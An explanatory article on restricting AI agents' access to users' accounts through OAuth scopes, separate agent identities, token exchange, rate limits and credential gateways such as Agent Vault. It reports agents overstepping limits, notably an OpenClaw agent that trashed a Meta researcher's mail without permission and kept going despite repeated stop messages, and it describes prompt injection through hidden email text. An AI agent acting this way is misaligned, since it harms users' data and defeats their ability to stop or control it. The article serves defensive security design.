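# Limiting what an AI agent can do with a user's accounts: separate credentials, rate limits, expiring access and approvals

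## What an agent can do with a user's credentials

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and online services. People use agents to sort their mail, move appointments, publish code and pay for things. Each of these tasks requires a credential, which is anything that proves a right to access a service, such as a password, an API key or a token. Users often give the agent whatever credential is most convenient, which commonly allows far more than the task needs. The alternative is to give each agent its own identity and credentials, with limits that software outside the model enforces. How useful those limits are depends on what an agent can do without them.

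### Passwords, keys and consent screens

The simplest arrangement is for the user to share their own login. The agent either gets the password or works in a browser where the user has already signed in. In that browser, a session cookie, a small piece of data the browser stores, takes the place of the password. The service then can't tell the agent from the user, and the agent can do nearly everything the user can. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps, uses roughly this arrangement for WhatsApp. Its developers say the login data is stored in a file on that computer. Anyone who can read the file can probably use the account. When a company team shares an agent, the developers advise against signing its machine in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager.

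An API key is a long secret string that a service issues for programs to use. It does not reveal the password, and the owner can revoke it without affecting anything else. Some services let the owner restrict a key to certain operations, while on others a key gives access to the whole account. Keys usually work until someone revokes them.

Google and many other large services let a user grant a program access through a consent screen, which follows a protocol named OAuth. The program sends the user to a page on Google's own site, and the user signs in there, so the program never sees the password. The page lists the scopes the program is requesting, which are sets of operations defined by the service, such as "view your email messages". If the user agrees, Google issues an access token. The program attaches the token to every request, and Google's servers refuse any request outside its scopes.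 Often the program also receives a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it trades for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The user may then never see the consent screen again. gogcli (2026), a command-line tool for Google accounts, advertises this as a feature: "authenticate once, use indefinitely".

### One mailbox and one small task

Suppose an agent's task is to look through a Gmail inbox and suggest what to archive. The agent needs to read mail but not change it. Google publishes a list of Gmail scopes, and five of them matter here.

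| Scope | What it lets a program do | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers such as sender and subject, without the text of messages | Often enough by itself |
| gmail.readonly | Read all messages and settings | Yes, if the suggestions depend on the text |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail; archive messages or move them to the trash | No |
| mail.google.com | All of the above, plus permanent deletion that skips the trash | No |
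| gmail.settings.basic | Change settings and filters | No |

Google asks developers to choose the narrowest scope that works, and to request the full-mailbox scope only if their program must delete messages immediately and permanently. The January 2026 version of gogcli nevertheless requested the full-mailbox and settings scopes by default. Unless the user named particular services, it also requested access to their calendar, contacts and every file in Google Drive. Someone who accepted those defaults to get archiving suggestions also allowed the agent to send mail in their name and permanently delete the whole mailbox. The agent could also create filters that would keep trashing new mail after the user revoked its token. By September 2026 the developers had reduced the default to gmail.modify plus settings, and added options for sending only and for reading and sending.

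Choosing a better scope only partly limits what the agent can do. If the user later wants the agent to archive messages as well, the narrowest Gmail scope that permits this is gmail.modify, which also lets the agent trash those messages and email everyone in the address book. Gmail's scopes also can't restrict the agent to ten messages or to newsletters, or end its access on Friday.

### Compromised agents and misbehaving agents

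An agent with a wide token can do harm because an outsider has taken control of it, or because it goes wrong unaided.

Attackers usually compromise an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. Email is a convenient way to do this, since anyone can send it. A message might contain, in white letters on a white background, a request to forward the latest password-reset emails to a stranger. Other agents share OpenClaw's exposure to this attack. Anthropic's Claude can also write and send email without approval if the user allows it, and Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* lists hidden prompts in incoming messages among the risks.

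Models have become harder to fool. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Even a 0.5% chance per attempt can add up, because sending mail costs an attacker almost nothing. If attempts were independent, each with chance *p* of success, at least one of *n* would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 63% for *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The same page cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them.

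An outsider can also steal the agent's credential by copying a token or key from the disk, then use it on another machine. The model can't refuse anything the outsider does there, so the only remaining limits are those that the service, or a system in front of it, applies to the credential.

An agent misbehaves when, without an attacker's involvement, it misreads an instruction, loses one, or does more than the user wanted. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* repeats a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after a software engineer, Chris Boyd, connected it to iMessage.

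Whether an agent has made a mistake or been hijacked affects which limits are worth having. A hijacker, unlike an agent that has made a mistake, searches for gaps in the agent's permissions. Read-only access to a mailbox rules out accidental deletion, but it does little against a hijacker who wants to read the mail and can get the agent to send the contents out by another route, such as a web request.

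### The deletion of Summer Yue's mail

The best-known case of an agent misbehaving in 2026 involved Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and tested it for weeks on a small email account. In February she gave it access to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

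The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. As a conversation nears that size, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a short summary. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the complete history stays on disk, and only what the model sees on its next turn changes. So if Yue is right, her rule was still on the Mac mini while the model worked from a summary that left it out.

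Yue's screenshots, which Willison describes, show the agent searching her inbox with gogcli commands. One step, which the agent labelled "Nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

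The stop messages failed because a chat message aborts an OpenClaw run only if it matches one of a fixed set of phrases. The model receives any other message as ordinary text. In release notes from just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the set, so it appears that neither had worked when Yue typed them. The phrase must still be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the examples in the notes.

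The cause of the deletion is less certain. Yue attributes it to compaction. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also said that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files and might have missed something. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, suggests the agent may have gone back to what it had been doing in the toy inbox. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered her rule, the agent's reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That is poor evidence against the compaction theory, because her question had just put the rule back into the model's context.

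Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200. Windows Central reports "hundreds", as does the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*. Gizmodo and Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), both say it deleted the director's entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

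The agent removed many messages from Yue's inbox without permission, probably hundreds, and continued after repeated orders to stop. Yue's posts, as Willison and Windows Central quote them, contain no number. The closest thing to a first-hand count is a message to her, reproduced by The Daily Star, in which the agent reported trashing and archiving "hundreds" of emails. Archived mail stays in the account, so the number deleted must be smaller than that total, and a model's report of its own actions is less reliable than a log. "Entire inbox" is hard to reconcile with a cut-off date, a keep list and a user who interrupted the job. It is unclear how many messages went to the trash. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, and none of these accounts shows that Yue lost any permanently.

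### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

Yue's rule existed only as text in the model's context. A model bases its next action on everything in that context and usually follows the instructions there, which is why the weeks with the toy inbox went well. But no separate mechanism checks the action against the instructions. An instruction can drop out of the context, as seems to have happened here, or other text can outweigh it, as happens in prompt injection. Google's servers never received the rule, so they carried out the agent's requests to trash mail, which came with a valid token whose scopes allowed it.

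OpenClaw's developers describe guardrails in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, as "soft guidance only". Hard enforcement comes from other parts of the software, such as rules on which tools an agent may use and approval prompts for commands. The developers deliberately leave those approval prompts off by default for a single trusted user, for convenience. After the incident, Yue's agent recorded in its memory file, as a hard rule, that it must show a plan and get approval first, but that rule is also only soft guidance.

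A read-only token would have made every trash command fail, regardless of what the model remembered, as long as the agent couldn't reach a broader credential on the same machine. The agent could still have made its suggestions. The gogcli tool already had a read-only option in January, under which any attempt to change something fails with an insufficient-scope error from Google. The scopes Yue granted are not public, but they evidently included permission to move mail.

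Trial runs cannot establish what an agent can do with a user's credentials either. Yue's weeks of testing covered only how the agent behaved. In their research survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an evaluation should also look at the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

### Least privilege and worst-case damage

The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For an ordinary program, a developer can work out those permissions from the code. Zhou and Zhang point out that with an agent, the user states a goal and the agent chooses operations as it gathers information, and that different routes to the same goal may require different permissions. Someone therefore has to guess in advance which permissions the agent will need. The guess tends to be too broad,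 because a missing permission causes an error on the first day, while an unneeded one goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

A surplus permission can increase the worst-case damage, which is the most harm an agent can do within its policy before someone stops it. Security writers call this the blast radius. It depends on the credentials and on how fast someone can intervene. A better model makes the worst case less likely but no less severe. If Yue had accepted gogcli's January defaults, the agent could have permanently deleted all her mail and Drive files and sent messages to anyone in her name. The damage might well have extended to her other accounts, since many services send password resets by email. She actually lost a small fraction of that. A misbehaving agent will often do far less than the worst-case damage, but a user who fears a hijacker should plan for the worst case.

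Four kinds of limit can reduce the worst-case damage if something outside the model enforces them, either the service or a credential gateway between the agent and the account. A separate identity with its own credentials lets the user give the agent less access than they have, and revoke it without locking themselves out. A rate limit caps how many requests, items or units of money the agent may use in a period. The claim that a rate limit would have cut Yue's loss to three emails depends on where the cap is set and how soon someone notices. Expiring access ends at a fixed time unless the agent asks again, so a forgotten or stolen token eventually stops working. Human approval holds chosen requests, such as deletions or payments, until a person approves or rejects them.

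## A separate identity for each agent

An agent identity is an identifier and accompanying proof that belong to one agent and to nobody else, not even its user. The other limits depend on it, because a service that can't distinguish an agent from its user can't hold the agent to a lower cap or an earlier expiry date. *Back to the Future*, by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says it has quickly become common for people to share their own personal and work credentials with agents.

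### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and separate identities

| Arrangement | What the service's log shows | What someone can revoke alone | What a hijacker inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows the user's login | The user, whoever acted | Nothing, or at best one browser session | Nearly everything the user can do there |
| Several agents share one service account | The account, but neither the agent nor the person it worked for | Nothing smaller than the whole account | Everything that any of those agents needs, for all their users |
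| Each agent has its own identity and also carries the user's | Both the user and the agent | One agent, or one user's grant to it | What that user granted to that agent |

When an agent uses its user's login, it is hard to tell afterwards which of them did what. South (2025) points this out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. Changing the password may stop the agent, but it also disrupts the user's access.

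A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have long used them for jobs such as nightly backups, which do the same thing for everyone. But an agent may serve many people with different rights. If its account can read the payroll because one manager needs access, a junior employee might persuade the agent to reveal it. South therefore recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output.

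An ordinary OAuth token falls between a borrowed login and a separate identity. The user can revoke it without revoking other access, and it can carry a client ID, which identifies the program that requested it. But two agents that use the same registered program have the same client ID, so the service still can't identify which of them deleted a file.

Microsoft (2026) reports that teams consistently fail to work out whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's delegated authority or a mixture of the two, and the answer determines who is accountable for a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners favour separate identities. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations to make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, in a passage quoted by Radiant Logic, a company that sells identity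 software.

### Delegation through token exchange

The usual way to put two identities into one token is OAuth token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The 2020 internet standard for this, *RFC 8693* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so any service that receives it treats the agent as the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token records that the agent is acting for the user.

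Suppose Maria wants an agent to read her inbox and suggest what to archive. A delegation could go as follows.

1. Maria signs in to her login provider, which issues a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends the provider this subject token, along with an actor token that represents the agent. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the scopes it needs.
3. The provider validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can settle this itself, through a field called "may_act" that lists who is eligible.
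4. The provider issues a new token for the mail service, possibly with fewer scopes than the agent requested.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its requests. The mail service checks it and can record both identities in its log.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "example-login",
  "aud":   "example-mail",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   { "sub": "mail-sorter-7" },
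  "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp":   1796472000
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the subject, Maria, and the "act" field identifies the actor, her agent. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permitted operations and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The issuer signs the token, so the agent can't change "mail.read" to something broader without invalidating the signature. The mail service can block mail-sorter-7 while Maria keeps using her account.

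The standard permits this arrangement but does not require it. A request without an actor token can produce only impersonation, and even when a request includes one, the provider decides whether to include both identities in the new token. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Maria revokes the token she started with, the mail service may keep accepting the new one until it expires, unless the provider has built a way to pass on the revocation.

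Services also record the actor in different ways. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent it across token types. This was an individual's draft with an expiry date of 1 November 2026, not an agreed standard. Meanwhile, companies have built their own versions. In Microsoft's, described in *Agent OAuth flows*, the agent can't open a consent screen, so a separate client application must obtain the user's token and pass it on.

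### Delegation that the user signs

In token exchange the login provider signs the result, so the mail service has to trust the provider that Maria agreed to it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user should sign the delegation. Their design has three tokens:

- **A user ID token**, which is the same token that login providers already issue when someone signs in.
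- **An agent-ID token**, which holds a unique identifier for the agent and can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
- **A delegation token**, which the user signs. It refers to the other two, for instance by including a hash (a short fingerprint) of each, and sets out the scope and the conditions under which the delegation remains valid.

A service that trusts the login provider can then verify that it is dealing with an agent and confirm whom the agent represents and what that person authorised.

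In one of their examples, a doctor's agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can only process text, but the portal treats it like a doctor and gives it a record that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received a description of the agent that included this limitation, it could have requested that a human review the video.

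South and colleagues also distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks ("draft a financial report") and limiting the resources it can use, such as a folder or a database. They recommend building on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly and they still hold if someone tricks the model. A user could write that the agent may use the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. A model would turn this into formal rules for the user to check before they took effect. The paper leaves the reliability of that translation to future work. The translation could be a serious weakness, since people who can't write formal rules may not notice when a model gets them wrong.

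### The intersection rule

A delegation should never give an agent more access than its user has. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the legal and economic side of delegation, includes this limit in its definition, under which the agent may do only what both the user's existing account privileges and the user's authorisation allow.

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is necessary, but often still allows too much. WorkOS, which sells login and permission software, gives the example of an engineer who needs full access to a company's live systems. An agent with the same access, meant only for routine cleanup, could delete those systems after misreading an instruction. The agent therefore needs its own, stricter limit. The organisation may also add restrictions that apply to all agents. Microsoft, for example, blocks agents in its company directory from administrative privileges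 that reach beyond a single user, but still lets them request permission to read one person's mail.

The agent's effective authority is the intersection of these sets, meaning the permissions that appear in all of them:

effective authority = user ∩ agent ∩ organisation

The sample agent in WorkOS's documentation finds sales prospects and can have at most two permissions, crm:read (look up customer records) and email:send. Suppose a sales manager runs it at a company that has temporarily barred all agents from sending email.

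| Permission | Manager has it | Within the agent's ceiling | Company allows it for agents | Agent can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crm:read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| crm:write | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| crm:delete | Yes | No | No | No |
| email:send | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The agent can look up customers for the manager and do nothing else. If the company lifts its ban on email, the agent can send email too, but it still can't change or delete a record, however convincing the instruction it receives. If a trainee without crm:read runs the same agent, it can't look up customers at all. When an agent acts for no particular user, only its own maximum permissions and the organisation's rules limit it.

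Some products deliberately depart from the rule. Microsoft's SRE Agent, which helps run systems on its Azure cloud service, first tries its own identity. If that identity lacks a permission, the agent can temporarily use a person's permissions, but only if someone with an administrator role for the agent authorises it. Its permissions are then closer to the union of the two sets than to their intersection. This is convenient for an agent that normally only reads data, but it makes the administrator's decision the main protection against a harmful change.

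The rule also applies to one permission at a time, but the harm may come from a combination. Microsoft warns that an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can look low-risk in each of them and still do things that nobody authorised as a whole. Permissions to read confidential files and to send email may each pass the test, but an agent with both can leak the files.

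### Proving that the request comes from the agent

The mail service in Maria's example can check that the token was issued to mail-sorter-7, but not that mail-sorter-7 is the program presenting it. Most tokens and API keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

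One remedy is workload attestation, in which the infrastructure verifies the identity of a running program. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. An operator registers in advance which program should receive which identity. When the agent starts, a trusted component checks facts about the program and the machine it runs on, then gives it a signed identity document. The system automatically replaces this short-lived document, so the agent needs no permanent password or key. South points out that this works only where the operator knows and controls the infrastructure. An airline's website can't inspect the machine on which a customer's agent runs. Attestation also doesn't detect when a malicious email has manipulated the agent, because the same program is still running.

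Another remedy, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), ties a token to a cryptographic key. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The login provider links the token to the public key, and the agent uses the private key to sign a proof for each request. Someone who copies only the token from a log can't produce that proof. But if the private key is in a file beside the token, malware can take both.

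Ganesan's own proposal, published in November 2026, adapts passkeys, the key pairs that let people sign in with a fingerprint or a PIN instead of a password. A passkey needs a human gesture each time, so an agent can't use one alone. In the proposal, a separate program called the Agent Authenticator holds a different key for every combination of agent and service, in a security chip where possible, and the model never has access to the keys.

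The user signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Before signing in to a service, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate, then signs a statement that includes the action, a one-time challenge from the service and a counter that must rise each time. If the counter doesn't rise, someone has probably cloned the key, and the service revokes it. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a prompt injection can't make the agent sign in to an imitation site with a real key.

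Services would also learn how well the agent's keys are protected, on a scale from 0 (keys held in software) to 3 (hardware that also isolates the agent's code). A package registry could require level 2 (dedicated secure hardware) before letting an agent publish anything.

No one has yet built the full system, so its security rests on an informal analysis. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't attest which program asked for a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the software check used instead. Hardware-held keys mainly protect against theft, but a hijacked agent could still misuse every service and action that its mandate permits.

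### One identity per agent, group or task

Whether an identity covers an agent or a single task or session determines how much one theft exposes and how much access one revocation cuts off. A permanent identity for each agent makes it easy to follow that agent's history over months, but permissions from old jobs tend to accumulate. A new identity for every task or session avoids this, but investigators then need a record that links those identities to the agent. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether identity data should be fixed or depend on the task, and leave the question open.

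Managing agent identities in groups is easier, but it can let one breach affect many agents. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, administrators create agents from a shared blueprint. Compass Security (2026) found that each agent identity holds its own permissions, while the blueprint holds the authentication credentials. An attacker who steals the blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as every agent created from it, even though the log would list the agents separately.

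Each agent should probably have one lasting identity, with separate credentials issued under it for each task or setting. South and colleagues suggest something similar for an assistant that someone uses both at work and at home. Each setting has its own credential, and services can refuse requests that cross between them, such as a request to use a work document to fill in a personal form. Ganesan's design gives a cloud agent a credential that lasts for one task. If a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent receives a new credential and the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

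### Sub-agents

Agents increasingly divide their work among other agents. Maria's travel planner might ask one sub-agent to search for flights and another to check her calendar. The flight searcher doesn't need access to the calendar, and neither sub-agent needs permission to pay. Each should receive only a subset of the planner's authority, so that authority shrinks with each delegation, a practice engineers call attenuation.

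If the login provider supports token exchange, the planner can ask it for a narrower token on the sub-agent's behalf. The provider records the chain of actors by nesting one "act" field inside another. However, the standard doesn't require the provider to narrow the token. Jones and colleagues also specify that services must ignore earlier actors in the chain when deciding on access. If the planner is compromised, its name in the chain can help an investigator, but a service can't refuse the request because the planner is listed there.

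Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that work without contacting the provider. The holder of a token can add a restriction, such as "calendar only", before passing it on, and the cryptography prevents the recipient from removing that restriction. Zhou and Zhang observe that a model may still select the scope, but cryptographic attenuation stops later delegations from expanding it. A model that picks too broad a scope at the start can undo much of the benefit. Budgets need separate treatment because all agents in a chain must draw on the same total.

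An organisation can also restrict who may delegate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations with a maximum chain length. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests rules on which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be competent at a task but unable to judge whether another agent is trustworthy. An agent that can't judge this might have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

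Revocation gets harder as chains get longer. When tokens can be narrowed offline, the provider may not know how many copies exist, and South describes cancelling them promptly as a largely unsolved problem. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify each other of revocations in near real time, but only if they have adopted it. South recommends deleting a compromised agent's registration as well as its tokens, because an attacker might otherwise use what remains of its identity to regain access.

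### Unsolved problems and NIST's project

South's assessment is that existing standards work reasonably well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation, with the user present. They work much less well across organisations, or when the agent continues for hours after the user has left. Three other gaps have no settled solution:

- **Shared agents.** A team may use one agent in a group chat whose members have different permissions. No popular protocol determines whose permissions should apply.
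- **Browser agents.** An agent that clicks through a website in the user's own session bypasses the tokens and scopes altogether. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, agents would sign their web requests, but this identifies the company or platform behind the agent and doesn't establish what the user allowed.
- **Privacy.** A stable identifier that makes an agent accountable also lets services compare notes on what its user does.

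NIST is working on part of this problem. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, and the demonstration is intended to produce a practical guide. Comments closed on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses and the demonstration was still "planned", according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November. The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and replaces the concept paper's "AI"), announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

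The project starts with agents inside companies and leaves public-facing and individual agents to possible later stages, so people who run their own agents will have to wait longer. NIST explains in its post that companies have little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell it from a human if the customer has shared a password with it. NIST expects customers to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

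### Identified agents and unwise requests

Critics object that separate identities let a service verify who is making a request, but not whether the request is a good idea. *Agent Identity Is Not Agent Authorization*, an article from the permissions company Permit.io, contrasts an ordinary program, which calls a payment service because it was coded to, with an agent that may do so because of something it inferred from an email thread. The inference could be mistaken, or an attacker could have planted it, and the agent's signature would be valid in either case.

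The objection is correct, because Summer Yue's agent could have trashed the same mail under its own identity if it had the same permissions. A clearer log and an easier way to cut the agent off would have helped only after the deletions had begun.

Identity does help where a service can check a request against the rights of the person behind it. ASD (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. A gym customer presumably has no right to remove other customers, so a booking system that applied the intersection rule would have refused that request, whatever the agent's reasons. The same check would have allowed the agent to book the wrong class, because any customer is entitled to make that booking.

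When a harmful request falls within everyone's permissions, the service needs another reason to refuse it, such as a cap the agent has reached or an approval it lacks. A separate identity lets the service apply those conditions to the agent but not to its user. For example, Maria could still delete a thousand messages at once, while her agent would have to ask before deleting any.

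## How a gateway checks a request and adds the credential

Many services have no way to restrict an agent without also restricting its user. Gmail, for example, has no setting that lets Maria's agent read her mail but makes it ask before sending any. Such restrictions can be added by a credential gateway, a service between the agent and the account. The gateway checks each request against the agent's policy and adds the real credential if the request passes. The agent never holds the credential, and nothing the model reads can change the policy.

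Companies keep their programs' keys in secrets managers, encrypted stores that provide a key on request but protect it only until a program fetches it. Cohen (2026), in *NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault*, points out that the key is then in the agent's environment, where a prompt injection can extract it. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, adds that an agent may reveal its key without any attack, by including it in a request for help from another program. An agent behind a gateway doesn't hold such a key, so it can't reveal it in either way.

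### NanoClaw and Agent Vault

NanoClaw is open-source software that runs each AI agent in its own Docker container, an isolated environment with separate files and processes. It first used its own gateway, which held every secret in memory. In March 2026 its developers switched to Agent Vault, a gateway made by OneCLI. They have since added Iron Proxy as an alternative, but Agent Vault remains the default.

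Suppose Maria runs her mail sorter on NanoClaw. She connects her Gmail account to Agent Vault through Google's consent screen, so Google's tokens go to the gateway, which encrypts and stores them. She then lets the agent use that connection. According to NanoClaw's documentation, if the agent later calls a service she hasn't connected, the gateway returns an error with a link that the agent can pass on to her. The documentation describes how the system should behave and is not evidence of how well it resists an attack.

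### The path of one request

When the agent decides to search Maria's inbox for newsletters, its request takes the following path, which OneCLI and NanoClaw describe between them.

1. The agent's software writes an ordinary request to Gmail. Some tools won't start unless they find a credential, so NanoClaw gives them files containing the placeholder "onecli-managed". The software attaches this placeholder where the token should be.
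2. A proxy setting in the container directs the request to the gateway. The software also sends an access token that identifies the agent to the gateway and is worthless at Google.
3. The gateway decrypts the connection and reads the request.
4. The gateway compares the request with its rules. A rule can match a host, path and method, or a named tool such as "search messages". If a rule blocks the request, the agent receives error 403 ("forbidden"). If the request exceeds a rate limit, the agent receives error 429 ("too many requests").
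5. If a rule requires approval, the gateway holds the request while a person decides.
6. The gateway looks for a credential that fits the host and path and that Maria has granted to this agent. It decrypts the credential and puts it in place of the placeholder.
7. The gateway forwards the request to Google and passes the response back unchanged.

Web encryption is designed to keep intermediaries out, so the gateway needs its own certificates to decrypt the connection. Fishner explains in *Building a Rust HTTPS Proxy for AI Agents* that the gateway generates a certificate for the requested address and signs it with its own certificate authority. The container trusts that authority, so the agent's software accepts the gateway as Gmail. The gateway then opens a second encrypted connection to the real Gmail and checks Google's certificate in the usual way. It can therefore read everything the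 agent sends and receives through it, including Maria's mail. Attackers use much the same technique to intercept web traffic, but here the machine's owner has set it up deliberately.

The gateway checks each request against the rules first and decrypts Maria's token only if the request is allowed. But it hides only the credentials it adds. An agent with permission to read mail can still read a password-reset link in the inbox or an API key that a colleague once emailed. A malicious email also reaches the model just as it would without a gateway.

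### How the rules combine

OneCLI changed its rule format during 2026. In March, a user could limit an agent to three Gmail requests an hour with a single command. Current servers reject requests to that older interface, and two levels of policy, organisation rules and grants, have replaced it. Organisation rules apply to everyone or to particular users and groups. OneCLI's *Create a policy rule (organization)* specifies that these rules can't name a specific agent. Grants can, and each one lets one agent use one credential.

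A new agent has no grants, so the gateway adds no credentials for it. According to OneCLI's *Agent Access*, a grant for a connected app can give full access or list individual tools. The user can allow a tool, require approval for each use, or block it, and a custom grant blocks every tool it doesn't list. Full access covers any tools the provider adds later, so the agent's access can expand without a new decision by the user.

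OneCLI's guide to rules gives an evaluation order that amounts to this:

```
first_match(rules, default):
    read the rules from the top
    at the first rule that matches the request, return its action
    if no rule matches, return the default

organisation = first_match(organisation rules, organisation default)
agent        = first_match(rules made from the agent's grants, their default)

1. If either result is "block", refuse the request (403).
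2. If the request exceeds a rate limit, refuse it (429).
3. If either result requires approval, hold the request,
   and refuse it unless a person approves.
4. Add the credential and forward the request.
```

This is a version of the intersection rule. An organisation rule that allows Gmail doesn't give any agent access to it, and a grant can't override an organisation's block. If one level allows a request and the other requires approval, the gateway requires approval.

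Within a level, the gateway applies the first rule that matches a request. If an administrator puts "allow Gmail" above "block deletion in Gmail", the gateway never reaches the block. Organisation rules take effect only after someone publishes them, while changes to grants apply at once, so removing a grant is the quicker way to cut off a misbehaving agent.

The free edition has no organisation level, so an agent's policy consists only of its grants. OneCLI's documentation describes rate limits only as part of organisation rules, and the approval option for individual tools depends on the user's plan. Users of the free edition may therefore be unable to set the three-per-hour cap that OneCLI and NanoClaw advertised in March.

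HashiCorp has announced a similar test with more conditions for Vault, its widely used secrets manager. Vault allows an agent's action only if the user's policies, the agent's own policies, an overall ceiling and the token for that particular request all permit it. The permission therefore covers one task and expires with the token. But in HashiCorp's example, the permitted action is reading a secret. Once the agent has read it, the problem Cohen describes returns, unless the secret is short-lived or useless elsewhere.

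### A request that passes and one that fails

Suppose Maria's grant allows the agent to search and read messages but requires approval before it sends any. Her employer's only organisation rule for Gmail also requires approval for sending, and the employer allows by default anything its rules don't mention.

| | Search for newsletters | Move a message to the trash |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Gmail | GET /gmail/v1/users/me/messages?q=newsletter | POST /gmail/v1/users/me/messages/18f2/trash |
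| Organisation rules | No match, so the default allows it | No match, so the default allows it |
| Agent's grant | Allows searching | Doesn't list trashing, so blocks it |
| Result | The gateway adds Maria's token and forwards the request | The agent gets error 403, and Google receives nothing |

The token in the gateway may well have permission to trash mail, but the gateway doesn't use it for that request. This lets Maria set limits that Google's scopes don't offer, such as letting an agent archive mail but not send it. OneCLI's Gmail catalogue lists changing labels, which is how Gmail archives a message, separately from sending. Each Gmail account is also a separate connection, so Maria could let the agent manage a test inbox but only read her real one.

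The 403 response includes a code for the reason and a header indicating to the agent's software that retrying the same request won't work. OneCLI leaves out that header for temporary problems, such as a rate limit or a gateway restart. Most refusals also include a link to the page where a person can change the relevant setting. An agent trying to finish its task may pass the link to Maria and ask her to loosen its grant. The agent could be mistaken or hijacked, so she should treat this as a request from the agent, not as advice from the gateway.

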